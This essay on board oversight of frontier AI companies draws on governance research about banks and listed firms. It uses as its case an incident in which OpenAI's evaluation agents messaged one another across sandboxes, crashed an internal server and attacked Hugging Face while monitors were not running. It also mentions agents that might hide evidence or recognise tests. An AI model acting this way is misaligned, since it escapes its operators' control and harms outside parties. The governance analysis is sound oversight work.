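| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that they need not stop it |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
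| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents had been exchanging messages for 60 days when the attack began. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages as early as May but did not understand what they meant. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until about a week afterward, when the victim had already gone public.

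The public still does not know when any director heard about these events, or whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had any role before the disclosure. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

Directors might not have prevented the attack even if staff had told them everything. A report in May that agents were leaving each other messages would have sounded odd, and the experts who saw it were not alarmed. The case for telling directors was much stronger by 4 July, because agents had damaged an internal system and the company was about to restart the same kind of evaluation. Even without understanding the exploit, a director could have asked what had changed since the crash and what would happen if the patch failed.

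Adams and Ferreira's model assumes that the chief executive is informed and chooses what to tell directors. It doesn't fit OpenAI well, because the information may have stopped several levels below him. Replacing a secretive chief executive with a candid one would not help if neither had heard about the message board.

OpenAI appears to have become faster at noticing such events, as in the DNS episode in September. This makes it possible to tell directors quickly, but someone still has to decide to tell them.

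### Internal audit

Companies outside AI have long faced the same difficulty with their accounts, and many have an internal audit team of employees who check whether the company's controls work but do not run those controls themselves. In many listed companies, the head of internal audit reports findings to a board committee and deals with an executive only on administrative matters. The White House accord has a similar internal layer that reports to the board committee.

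An audit could have found at least one weakness before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring models it used internally, but according to Not For Private Gain, it later acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this ...". An auditor could have looked for such a gap by comparing a list of current evaluations with a list of monitored ones. This takes access and persistence more than a deep understanding of how the models work.

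An audit team's reporting line matters more than its title. If the chief executive sets the head of audit's pay and can dismiss her, she has a reason to soften a finding before it reaches the board. Directors would need to control her appointment, pay and dismissal, and meet her regularly without executives present. Even then, spending most of her time among the people she audits could influence what she reports.

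Auditors are also better at checking known controls than at finding dangers that the company has no controls for. An audit in May might have confirmed that every sandbox met its specification but missed that agents had found a way to communicate between sandboxes.

### Direct access to safety staff

Directors can also speak to the people who run the evaluations. Before a major release, a committee might meet the leaders of the cyber and biology teams separately and ask each one which result worries them most. Board papers tend to combine such answers into a single assessment that everyone can accept, which can leave out the most useful concerns.

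A reorganisation at OpenAI makes this more important. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks.

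Directors who hear only from Jain rely on one executive to summarise three complicated subjects in a short meeting. If they also hear from the three leaders, they can find out what the summary left out. But they would then have to combine the accounts themselves, and everyone could still miss a risk that no team covers.

Staff may also hesitate to contradict an executive who decides their promotions, but people who are leaving have less to lose. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. The two events may be unrelated. A committee could routinely interview every senior safety employee who resigns, so that no interview looks like an accusation. These interviews would come late, though, since an employee may have worried about a problem for months before resigning.

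A director's own contacts can also help. The OpenAI Foundation says that Paul Christiano, who joined its board in September, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he may know whom to call and which answers to doubt. But such contacts depend on one director's friendships, and a committee can lose them when that director leaves.

### Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower channel lets employees send a warning without waiting for a director to ask. Anthropic sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer directly to at least one director. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, one of the laws behind OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, goes further by requiring large developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous internal way to report dangers. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors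 at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a report.

This rule takes away much of management's discretion over whether directors hear a complaint, but a quarterly deadline can be too slow for a frontier AI company. OpenAI's disclosure came 70 days after the first messages on the improvised board. A complaint made partway through that period could have met the legal deadline and still reached directors after the attack. A company could fix this by sending urgent reports to the committee's chair immediately.

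Executives can often guess who made an anonymous complaint, because only a few people may know about a particular evaluation. Directors may also find it hard to ask an anonymous employee the technical questions they need answered to judge whether to worry. And employees can report only what they recognise as a danger. The team that noticed the message board in May did not understand its significance, so its members would have had no reason to report it.

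### Fixed triggers for telling directors

The remaining option is to agree in advance on a list of events that staff must report to the committee. Adams and Ferreira point out that directors on ordinary boards could in principle punish a chief executive for withholding information, but they often don't know what information they need, so they can't say what he should have told them. A written list makes omissions easy to identify.

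How well the list worked would depend on its wording. A rule to report "serious" incidents leaves the judgement to staff, and on 27 June OpenAI's responders judged that they did not need to stop the evaluation. A rule that named specific events would leave them less discretion. It could require a report whenever agents in separate sandboxes communicate, a model reaches the internet without permission, or a model's actions bring down a company system. Under the last requirement, directors would have received a notice on 4 July, a week before the attack. Under the first, they could have received one in May, because staff would have needed only to see the messages, not understand them.

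For releases, the list could include making a model available to any new group of users, however small, and any decision that a model does not need a safety review. Going by the sworn accounts of events in 2022 and 2023, this would have covered ChatGPT, the deployment in India and GPT-4 Turbo. Legal staff or staff on the deployment safety board could send the notice, so that it would not depend on the person who wanted the release.

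Broad triggers would produce many false alarms. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If a company sent 40 notices a year and each took a director 20 minutes to read, she would spend about 13 hours on them, which is manageable. The greater danger is that she would start skimming the notices after many had proved to be false alarms. Sending a short notice for every event on the list, but holding meetings for only a few, would limit the burden without letting management choose what directors see.

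The committee also has to update its list of triggers as models change. Few people would have thought in 2024 to include agents leaving messages for one another, and any list written today will probably omit the next surprise. After each incident, the committee could identify which existing trigger should have fired, or what new trigger would have.

Outsiders can judge these arrangements only if companies publish both when staff discovered an incident and when directors heard about it. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include these dates in the first annual report on its mission, which its agreements with the two attorneys general require. The dates would disclose no technical secrets, and they would show whether the committee learned of the July attack before the public did.

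## How much technical knowledge directors need

Timely warnings help only if directors understand them. A safety report on a frontier model can draw on machine learning, statistics, computer security and biology, and hardly anyone knows all four well. How much of this a director needs to know depends on what the board is trying to do.

### Three levels of knowledge

A director might know enough to follow a safety report, to find its weak point, or to produce a rival assessment. The table applies these levels to the earlier hypothetical example, in which six of 400 attempts to trick a model into writing a cyberattack succeeded and the company's limit was 2%.

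| Level of knowledge | What the director can do with the result | Board's job that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Following the report | See that 1.5% is below the limit, and know what staff counted as a success | Approving strategy |
| Finding its weak point | Ask whether 400 attempts were enough, and whether the testers were as skilled as real attackers | Testing strategy |
| Producing a rival assessment | Design new attacks, run them and estimate the success rate independently | Setting strategy |

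To follow a report, a director has to know which safeguards were on during a test and which conclusions are measurements rather than staff's judgement. If she can't tell, her vote depends mostly on how confident the presenter sounds. But a director who can only follow a report will nearly always agree with a well-written one, because it gives the reasons for its conclusion and few against it.

To test a strategy, a board needs at least some directors who can find its weak points. This doesn't always take a background in AI. Anyone who has worked with clinical trials or insurance claims could ask whether 400 test attempts were enough. But judging whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities probably takes someone who has done such testing.

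A committee with the final say on releases needs members who can notice what staff missed or underrated. OpenAI's committee can halt a release that the company's thresholds permit, but it has little reason to do so unless a member notices such a problem.

Setting strategy requires more technical knowledge than the board's other jobs. Directors who want to replace a general release with a staged one need estimates of the risk of each, and management may have studied only the plan it prefers. A former AI researcher on the board might be able to estimate these risks herself for a year or two. After that, her practical knowledge would start to go out of date unless she kept doing research.

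### Experts on bank boards

There are too few frontier AI companies for a statistical study of their boards. Banks are a reasonable substitute because their business is also hard for outsiders to assess, and their failures also hurt people other than their shareholders.

The usual argument for appointing experts is that they understand the company's problems and can evaluate what managers tell them. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* calls this the "expert monitor" hypothesis. Most bank boards, however, have appointed few such experts. Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Boards of Banks*, collected the career histories of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. Typically, only one outside director in seven had ever held a managerial job at a bank. Those who had were in demand for other boards too, so a shortage of candidates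 probably explains part of the low numbers.

Some well-known failures seem to support the hypothesis. In 2007, Lehman Brothers' board included directors with backgrounds in theatre, broadcasting and acting, but only one with prior banking experience. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, several commentators blamed its directors' lack of banking expertise. Ferreira and colleagues take no position on whether more experienced directors would have done better.

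*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better. During the crisis, these banks performed much worse.

An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), indicates the size of the effect, using data on up to 322 banks a year with more than $1 billion in assets between 2003 and 2008. It counted directors as experts if they worked in finance, taught it or a related subject, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the banks had none.

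The average bank's shares lost 40% of their value over 2007 and 2008. A bank whose proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher (roughly, the typical gap between a bank and the average) lost about a further 5%. Accounting for property lending and similar exposures removed the relationship in the full sample, but not in the larger half of the banks. Large banks with more experts also had less capital to absorb losses.

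Experts may have encouraged risk because they understood it well. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout let a bank's shareholders keep the gains from a gamble without bearing all the losses. An investment with a 90% chance of making $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $12 billion loses $300 million on average. But if shareholders can lose at most $5 billion, they gain $400 million on average. A director who doesn't understand the investment may reject it out of caution, while an expert acting for shareholders will approve it.

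If this explanation is right, expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever aim they have. The members of OpenAI's committee are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, so their expertise should be less likely to encourage profitable risks. This would be a greater concern at a company that recruits AI experts as directors and rewards them with shares.

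### Why the bank studies don't prove that experts cause risk

Because banks choose their directors, it is hard to tell what effect the directors had. A bank that plans to trade complicated mortgage securities has good reason to recruit directors who understand them. It would then have more expert directors than other banks and larger losses in a crisis, even if those experts had argued for caution.

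Minton and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Boards changed too little over the period for the researchers to compare each bank before and after it appointed an expert, and they can't rule out that the banks would have done even worse without the experts. In the 2012 version of their paper, they do reject one selection explanation for their results, that powerful chief executives chose experts who would rubber-stamp risky plans.

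The same difficulty would affect any study of AI companies. A company might appoint a cybersecurity specialist to its board because its next model will be unusually good at hacking. If it later had more incidents than a rival with a weaker model and no specialist, this would be poor evidence that the specialist didn't help.

Results from European banks are mixed. In a sample of 72 listed banks, Mateus found that the better performers in the crisis had more banking experts on their supervisory boards. But in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found that at 200 German regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009, more financial expertise was associated with more risk and no better performance. Pressure from stock-market investors is an unlikely explanation, because cooperative banks belong to their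 members. Froneberg and colleagues suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on the boards.

### When other directors defer to the experts

In *When experts become liabilities* (2016), Almandoz and Tilcsik also suggest that some small American banks failed partly because of overconfidence. They studied 1,307 local banks between 1996 and 2012 to see whether the share of directors with careers in banking was related to the banks' survival. In their summary for LSE, they report no clear relationship across the whole sample. But among banks facing a lot of uncertainty because they were growing quickly, lending in unusual markets or competing hard for local customers, those with a higher proportion of bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

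IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) describes what the two researchers also learned from interviews with 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. Long experience can make experts slow to adapt to new conditions and too sure of their own forecasts. One banker boasted that every deal was doable for someone who knew how to structure it. Other directors hesitate to challenge experts, and experts may hide gaps in their knowledge because everyone expects them to know the answer.

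Deferring to the most senior expert can waste much of the benefit of having several. Suppose each expert has a one-in-three chance of noticing a flaw in a safety evaluation. If three experts read the evaluation independently, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 70%. If two of them adopt the most senior expert's view instead, the chance falls to 33%. A committee could easily reduce this problem by asking members to send written comments before they hear each other's views.

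Selection could affect this study too, since a bank that plans to grow quickly may recruit bankers as directors to help. The interviews also show how people in banking explain what happens on boards, and those explanations may not be the reasons particular banks failed. Still, expert-heavy boards did badly in conditions that seem much like those at a frontier AI company, which grows fast, sells something unfamiliar and has aggressive competitors.

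AI safety researchers may not make the same mistakes as bankers, though, because they build their careers on finding out how systems fail rather than on making loans. If a committee of safety researchers became overconfident, it might overestimate the danger and hold back a model that was safe to release.

Most of the boards in Almandoz and Tilcsik's sample had at least two bankers among about ten directors. They suggest balancing the bankers with experts from other professions, and don't recommend keeping experts off boards. Fan and Nguyen's proposed committee of AI safety experts would not have that balance.

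### Directors who know about technology

The best-known research on directors' technical knowledge is more favourable to experts, but also easier to misread. In *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Peter Weill and colleagues searched the biographies of 40,000 directors for words suggesting digital business experience. They classed 24% of the boards of US-listed companies with revenue above $1 billion as "digitally savvy". Companies with such boards did about 30% better than the others on several measures, including growth in market value.

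Companies with one or two digitally savvy directors did no better than companies with none, so the researchers counted a board as digitally savvy only if it had at least three. One chair told them that when the board had two such directors, "they talked mostly to each other".

Woerner recounts in *Digitally Savvy Boards* (2025) that the team repeated the analysis in 2024. By the original criteria, 72% of boards were now digitally savvy, and the researchers found no statistically significant link with financial performance. They then updated their keywords to include newer technologies such as AI, and searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 companies. By the new criteria, 26% of boards qualified. Their companies' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) was 10.9 percentage points above their industry average, while the other companies were 3.8 points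 below theirs.

A gap of almost 15 points is far too large to credit to a few directors. Companies that are already doing well attract fashionable directors more easily, and they may also be quicker to mention AI in the biographies they publish. The savvy companies in the study were also much larger, with an average market value $15.5 billion above their industry's. Return on equity measures profit, which a company can increase by releasing a dangerous model early.

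The 2024 result is more useful as a warning that expertise goes out of date quickly. Knowledge that set a quarter of boards apart in 2019 was common five years later. Knowledge of frontier AI may go out of date even faster, so a committee should check that a director appointed for her technical knowledge in 2024 is still up to date in 2026.

Appointing an expert also doesn't guarantee the board will use her expertise. In *Enhancing AI Governance*, a report from the index company MSCI, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood studied 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. The share with an AI expert on the board rose from about 15% in late 2021 to 25% in mid-2025. But only 14% had an expert who met all five of the report's conditions for being effective: expertise, independence, a financial stake in the company's long-term success, enough time, and a role such as a committee seat.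 Experts most often lacked the last of these.

The study doesn't test whether meeting these conditions improves oversight. The financial condition would also be strange for a safety committee, because a director can meet it by owning at least $150,000 of the company's shares, which would give her a reason to favour profitable releases.

### What surveys say about boards in general

Surveys suggest that most boards have only begun to deal with AI. In a 2025 survey of 211 respondents by NACD, an American association of company directors, more than 62% said their boards set aside time to discuss AI. Only 23% of boards had assessed how AI might disrupt their company, and 21% had checked where the company was already using it (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025, *Implementing AI Governance*).

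Few directors have technical knowledge of AI. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 directors with AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. In a survey in Corporate Board Member's *How Boards Are Rethinking Risk, Data And AI*, 8% of respondents said their board had strong AI expertise, and 28% wanted it in their next director.

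Nearly all of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models. A typical board in the NACD survey worries about which AI tools will pay for themselves, and it needs only directors with a general understanding of AI. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) cites advice from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton that the right arrangement depends on each company's needs and its relationship to technology. By that standard, a company whose product can break into well-protected systems needs much more expertise than a supermarket with a chatbot. The surveys are more relevant to recruitment, because frontier AI companies recruit directors from the same small pool. The best candidates may also already work for a competitor.

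### Who sits on the safety committees

OpenAI's committee has at least two members who could find technical weaknesses in a safety report. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist and should be able to question how staff designed an evaluation and whether the results support their conclusion. Because he has chaired the committee since 2024, he can also compare what staff predicted about earlier models with what happened after release, which a new member with the same technical knowledge couldn't do.

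Paul Christiano's strength is alignment, on which he led research at OpenAI. In his statement on joining the committee, he worried that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He is therefore well placed to judge whether a test shows that a model behaves well or only that it has learned to look well behaved. For example, Astra never attempted an attack in OpenAI's simulated tests, and he could ask whether it had recognised them as tests.

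Christiano also has firm views about where AI is heading. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that the six months after that could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. These views may make him quicker to find flaws in arguments that a model is safe than in arguments that it is dangerous. That bias is useful on a committee that mostly hears from people who want to release models, provided other members are willing to disagree with him.

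Neither man is a biologist, so both would presumably need help assessing a claim that a model gives little assistance in making a biological weapon. Vas Narasimhan, who is on Anthropic's committee, may be better at this. He runs a drug company, and drug companies must produce evidence of safety before they sell a product, then watch for side effects in a much larger population. He should know to ask whether staff chose their measure of success before they saw the results, and what they will monitor after release. As a chief executive, he also knows how a management team presents a product it wants to sell, though running a large company may limit the time he can give to the committee.

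Chris Liddell, the committee's other member, is a former White House official, so he should be able to judge how officials would react to a release and when the company should warn them about a dangerous capability. That was a practical question when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and an AI researcher might not have known which officials to contact.

Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell made his career in AI research. They can probably follow a safety report and find weaknesses in the process behind it, but they may miss a technical flaw, such as a test that failed to draw out a model's full abilities. Anthropic could fix this by adding a committee member with experience evaluating models, who would also offer a third opinion when the other two disagree.

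A director's career is only a rough guide to how they behave in meetings. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it doesn't have to disclose much. A director with no technical training who reads all the board papers and keeps asking questions may be more useful than a distinguished scientist who only skims them.

### Advisers who work for the board

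Directors can get some of the technical knowledge they lack from an outside adviser. In a foreword to the MSCI report, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests that a board could have an independent AI expert report to it regularly, either instead of appointing one as a director or in addition. Such an adviser could read the full evaluation data, talk to the staff who produced it, and give directors a short list of questions before they meet management. Directors could also ask the adviser basic questions they would be embarrassed to ask in front of the chief executive.

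Advisers would cost little for a frontier AI company. Three advisers paid $1 million each would cost $3 million a year, a fortieth of the revenue that the company in the invented example lost through its two-week delay. With several advisers, the committee could cover cybersecurity, biology and alignment without giving a seat to a specialist in each.

The committee would have to control the advisers' appointment and pay, as with the head of internal audit. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people a board oversees dictate the terms of the oversight. An adviser whom management chose, or who hopes for a job at the company, could create this problem. Independent advisers may be hard to find, since many people with up-to-date knowledge of frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

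Advisers also don't solve the problem of deference. Tufford and colleagues warn of "authority bias", in which directors accept an expert colleague's view without checking it themselves, and directors could just as easily defer to an adviser. Directors still need to know enough to notice when an adviser hasn't answered the question.

### A second evaluation team

A second team can produce the rival assessment that part-time directors can't. It should design its tests before it sees the first team's results, so that it isn't tempted to stop when it gets a similar number. It should also report directly to the committee.

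A second testing team helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each team misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if half of each team's misses have a common cause, such as a model that detects when it is being tested, both will miss it about 11% of the time. A second team with different tools and training is therefore more useful than one that repeats the first team's work.

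A second team also creates more false alarms. If each team wrongly reports a danger in 5% of safe models, and the company stops whenever either team reports one, it will stop for almost 10% of safe models. Directors will then have to work out why the teams disagree.

Directors may find it easier to compare two reports than to assess one alone, because they can ask why the results differ. For instance, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the company's own because METR counted unreleased models. A director could understand that explanation without knowing how either group built its index, and could then judge which figure was more relevant to the decision she faced.

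### Asking experts to argue

The third substitute is to have experts who disagree argue in front of the directors. In the bank study, boards with fewer bankers seemed better at challenging proposals, and IESE suggests that boards need members who will play devil's advocate. A director with no technical background may be unable to find the flaw in an argument herself, but she can hear another expert point it out and watch how the first responds.

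In November, METR raised the question of whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which would have been a suitable case. The board could have invited METR and the Anthropic staff responsible for the assessment to explain their reasoning, with the unredacted evidence available to both. Each side could have written a short argument in advance, answered the other's, and named a result that would change its mind.

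In a debate, the better speaker may win even with the weaker case. A debate with one expert on each side can also make a fringe view look as credible as one that most specialists hold, so directors should ask how many others in the field agree with each speaker. Staff asked to oppose their own chief executive's plan may do it half-heartedly, which would leave directors too confident in the plan.

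Written predictions would help with the first problem. If one expert expects fewer than three confirmed misuses in the first six weeks and another expects more than ten, the committee can check after release who was closer. Over several releases, it would build a record of whose judgement to trust, though the record would be less useful for rare disasters, which may never happen during any director's term.

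These substitutes work better if directors practise using them. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company that put its directors through a simulated lawsuit over AI discrimination and found gaps in its procedures. A frontier AI company could do the same with its own incidents. For example, OpenAI's committee could give a new member only the information staff had just before they resumed cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, and ask her what she would want to find out before letting the evaluations resume.

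## Whether board scrutiny changes what companies do

Well-informed directors can ask good questions without changing the company's plans. The studies below look for signs that board scrutiny affects company decisions. They cover state-owned businesses in Israel, American banks and large American listed companies, so their results don't apply directly to frontier AI companies.

### What directors do in meetings

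Companies rarely let outsiders see their board minutes. For *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies, nine wholly owned by the government and two about half owned by it. The minutes cover 402 board and committee meetings, from one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 items that directors discussed, noting whether they asked for more information, changed the proposal or voted against it.

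| What directors did | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Asked for further information or an update | 270 |
| Changed the proposal or worked out their own | 228 |
| Voted wholly or partly against management's proposal | About 35 |

Directors cast 2.5% of their votes against management. On business matters, such as projects and partnerships, the figure was only 1%, or about two votes. Management offered directors more than one option in just 1% of decisions. Some directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. When one board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, it refused for months and told the parties to agree among themselves.

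Directors were much more active before the vote. They did at least one of the things in the table in 63% of meetings, so a board can be active even if it almost never votes no. This fits the view that directors find it easier to test a plan than to reject it. Zico Kolter described a similar pattern in his testimony about OpenAI's safety committee.

Asking a question doesn't necessarily change the outcome, though. Two of the Israeli companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One board accepted a total cost without learning the assumptions behind it, and approved the plan almost immediately. The other received a detailed breakdown, asked how the company would choose who could retire, waited until the next meeting for the answer, and then approved its plan too. The second board knew much more about what it was approving, but the minutes don't show whether its plan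 was better.

Directors also sometimes backed down. Two boards thought their company's proposed budget was far too large. One demanded a new budget with deep cuts. At the other company, the chief executive said he saw the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original figures.

Only 15 of the 2,459 items were about strategy, while about two-thirds concerned supervision, such as audits, contracts and staff benefits. One board spent two meetings rewriting the policy on company cars. When a company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive negotiated with several replacements, chose one and informed the board. Directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

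A frontier AI company could likewise present a large computing contract or a wider internal deployment to its board as a decision management had already made. Directors would then have little to test, however good their questions were. Directors did ask for more information on four of the 15 strategic items, the highest rate for any topic. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that directors will question strategy if someone puts it on the agenda.

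The study offers some support for using committees. The odds that directors asked for more information were roughly 70% lower in a full board meeting than in a committee, after accounting for attendance and directors' backgrounds. This may be because committees get more detailed items, which invite more questions. Directors made fewer requests for information in meetings with a higher proportion of outside directors, and more in meetings whose members had more executive experience.

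The main weakness is the sample of eleven companies in one small country. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and did not need good results to be reappointed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations, in which a chief executive might drop a plan because he knew the board would dislike it.

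Even the press cannot see some of a board's influence. During the year, four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive, and in at least two cases directors had forced out someone who might have appeared to leave voluntarily. One of these chief executives had stopped reporting operating figures to the board as they got worse. After many months, directors told him privately that they had lost confidence in him. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

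American directors describe similar habits. For *Corporate directors' implicit theories of the roles and duties of boards*, Boivie, Withers and colleagues (2021) interviewed 50 people, nearly all of whom had served on a listed company's board. Most thought they served shareholders best by helping management, while a minority saw their main task as protecting shareholders and kept some distance from management. But almost all described themselves as executives' strategic partners, and they said boards virtually never try to vote down management's decisions.

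Scott Graffin, one of the researchers, said in Terry College of Business' *Corporate board members feel their role is to support CEOs or fire them* that directors "want the firm to be well run, but they don't want to run it". One director told the researchers that if a chief executive keeps making the wrong decisions, the board should find somebody else to make them. This approach gives a chief executive several chances to be wrong before the board acts, which is dangerous when the first bad release could do most of the damage, though it may be sensible when each mistake only costs money.

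A board can work in partnership with management and still test its strategy seriously. One chief executive described showing an unfinished strategy to directors individually and taking their advice. He then brought a fuller version to the whole board, which challenged its assumptions and helped to "poke holes in it". The directors got involved while the plan was still easy to change. However, the chief executive decided when to show it to them, and they did not try to choose a different strategy.

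Many of the directors had little faith in monitoring. They said they couldn't stop someone determined to commit fraud and often couldn't tell in advance whether a decision was right. Boivie and other colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in their 2016 review. The directors also saw board service as a way of giving back, and Boivie and colleagues found that this made them very unwilling to tolerate conflict in the boardroom. Experienced directors recruited from ordinary companies to a safety committee may bring the same reluctance.

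The researchers found their interviewees through executive education centres at two universities, by email, and by asking directors to recommend others. People who volunteer for interviews may be unusually cooperative, and they may recommend colleagues who think like them. Directors also have a reason to say that nobody could have caught a fraud, since this excuses them if they miss one. But the interviews match the Israeli minutes on how rarely boards vote against management, even though the two studies used different methods in different countries.

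### Risk controls and losses in the 2008 crisis

Minutes and interviews show what directors do, but not whether it prevents losses. The best way to find out is probably to compare banks with one another before and during the financial crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the assets in the US banking system in 2007.

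The researchers scored each bank on the strength and independence of its risk management. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer, who manages risk across the whole bank, and two concern the board committee that oversees risk.

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Presence | Whether the bank has a chief risk officer |
| Rank | Whether the risk officer is an executive officer |
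| High pay | Whether the risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives |
| Relative pay | The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay |
| Committee experience | Whether any independent director on the committee has worked in banking or finance |
| Committee activity | Whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks |

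They combined the components using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the components to capture as much of the variation among the banks as possible. This meant they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better shareholder returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower "tail risk", measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 11% lower tail risk during the crisis.

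Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The average fall on a bank's worst days was 4.7%, so a reduction of this size would bring that to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a worthwhile but modest improvement. The estimated effect on profits during the crisis was much larger, at 89% of the average return on assets. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the crisis figures because banks may have differed in ways the study could not measure.

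The researchers also tried to separate the risk officer's influence from the board's. During the crisis, higher relative pay for the risk officer was mainly associated with higher profits, while an experienced and active board committee was mainly associated with fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better shareholder returns. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for board oversight, but it is fragile. Over the longer period, the committee measure had no clear relationship with tail risk. In comparisons of each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a clear relationship with tail risk, although the full index still did.

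It is also unclear how the better-scoring banks avoided losses. They seemed at first to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, which could explain it. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more standing, so the risk officers may not have caused the lower losses. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own appetite for risk shouldn't have much influence on its peers' reforms. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. The researchers concluded that changes in banks' attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result, though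 they thought such changes explained part of it. Their method assumes that peers' reforms affected a bank's later losses only through that bank's own controls, an assumption nobody can fully verify.

Their results also suggest that a company may not learn from a near miss. The Russian financial crisis of 1998 caused heavy losses at some American banks. The banks that had the worst trading days that year had weaker risk management than the others over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster. An AI company might respond better to an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but its directors should check what it has changed.

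Appointing a risk officer was not enough either. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, at the height of the crisis. Similarly, outsiders learn little from hearing that an AI company has a head of safety. They would learn more from knowing whether that person is an executive officer, how their pay compares with the chief executive's, and how often the board's safety committee meets. Anthropic is now a listed company, so it should have to disclose what its highest-paid executives earn, which would help with the pay comparison.

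### What intense monitoring costs

Scrutiny takes up directors' time and may change how the chief executive behaves. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) studied large, medium-sized and smaller American companies in the S&P 1500 index between 1998 and 2006. It classed a board as "monitoring intensive" if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three committees that do most of a board's monitoring, which are the audit, executive pay and director nomination committees.

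Such boards monitored better. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, and they gave executives less excess pay, meaning pay above what the company's circumstances would predict. Their companies also relied less on discretionary accounting adjustments, which can make profits look better than they are.

But the same companies made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They also innovated less, as measured by R&D spending and patent quality. Faleye and colleagues suggest that a chief executive will try a risky project only if he believes the board will tolerate failure, and will choose something routine if he thinks directors are mainly looking for his mistakes.

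Overall, intensive monitoring hurt shareholders more than it helped them. Companies with monitoring-intensive boards had a lower Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Faleye and colleagues found that the net harm was greatest at complex companies and at those where acquisitions or innovation were important sources of value. Frontier AI companies are complex and depend on innovation, so on this evidence their shareholders would have particular reason to worry about too much monitoring.

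According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, the share of S&P 1500 boards that fit the definition rose from 48% in 2000 to 65% in 2004, after new laws and stock-exchange rules gave independent directors more to do. The share was still 61% in 2011. In a sample of 40 large companies, the three committees held a combined 12 meetings a year in 2000 and 19 in 2011.

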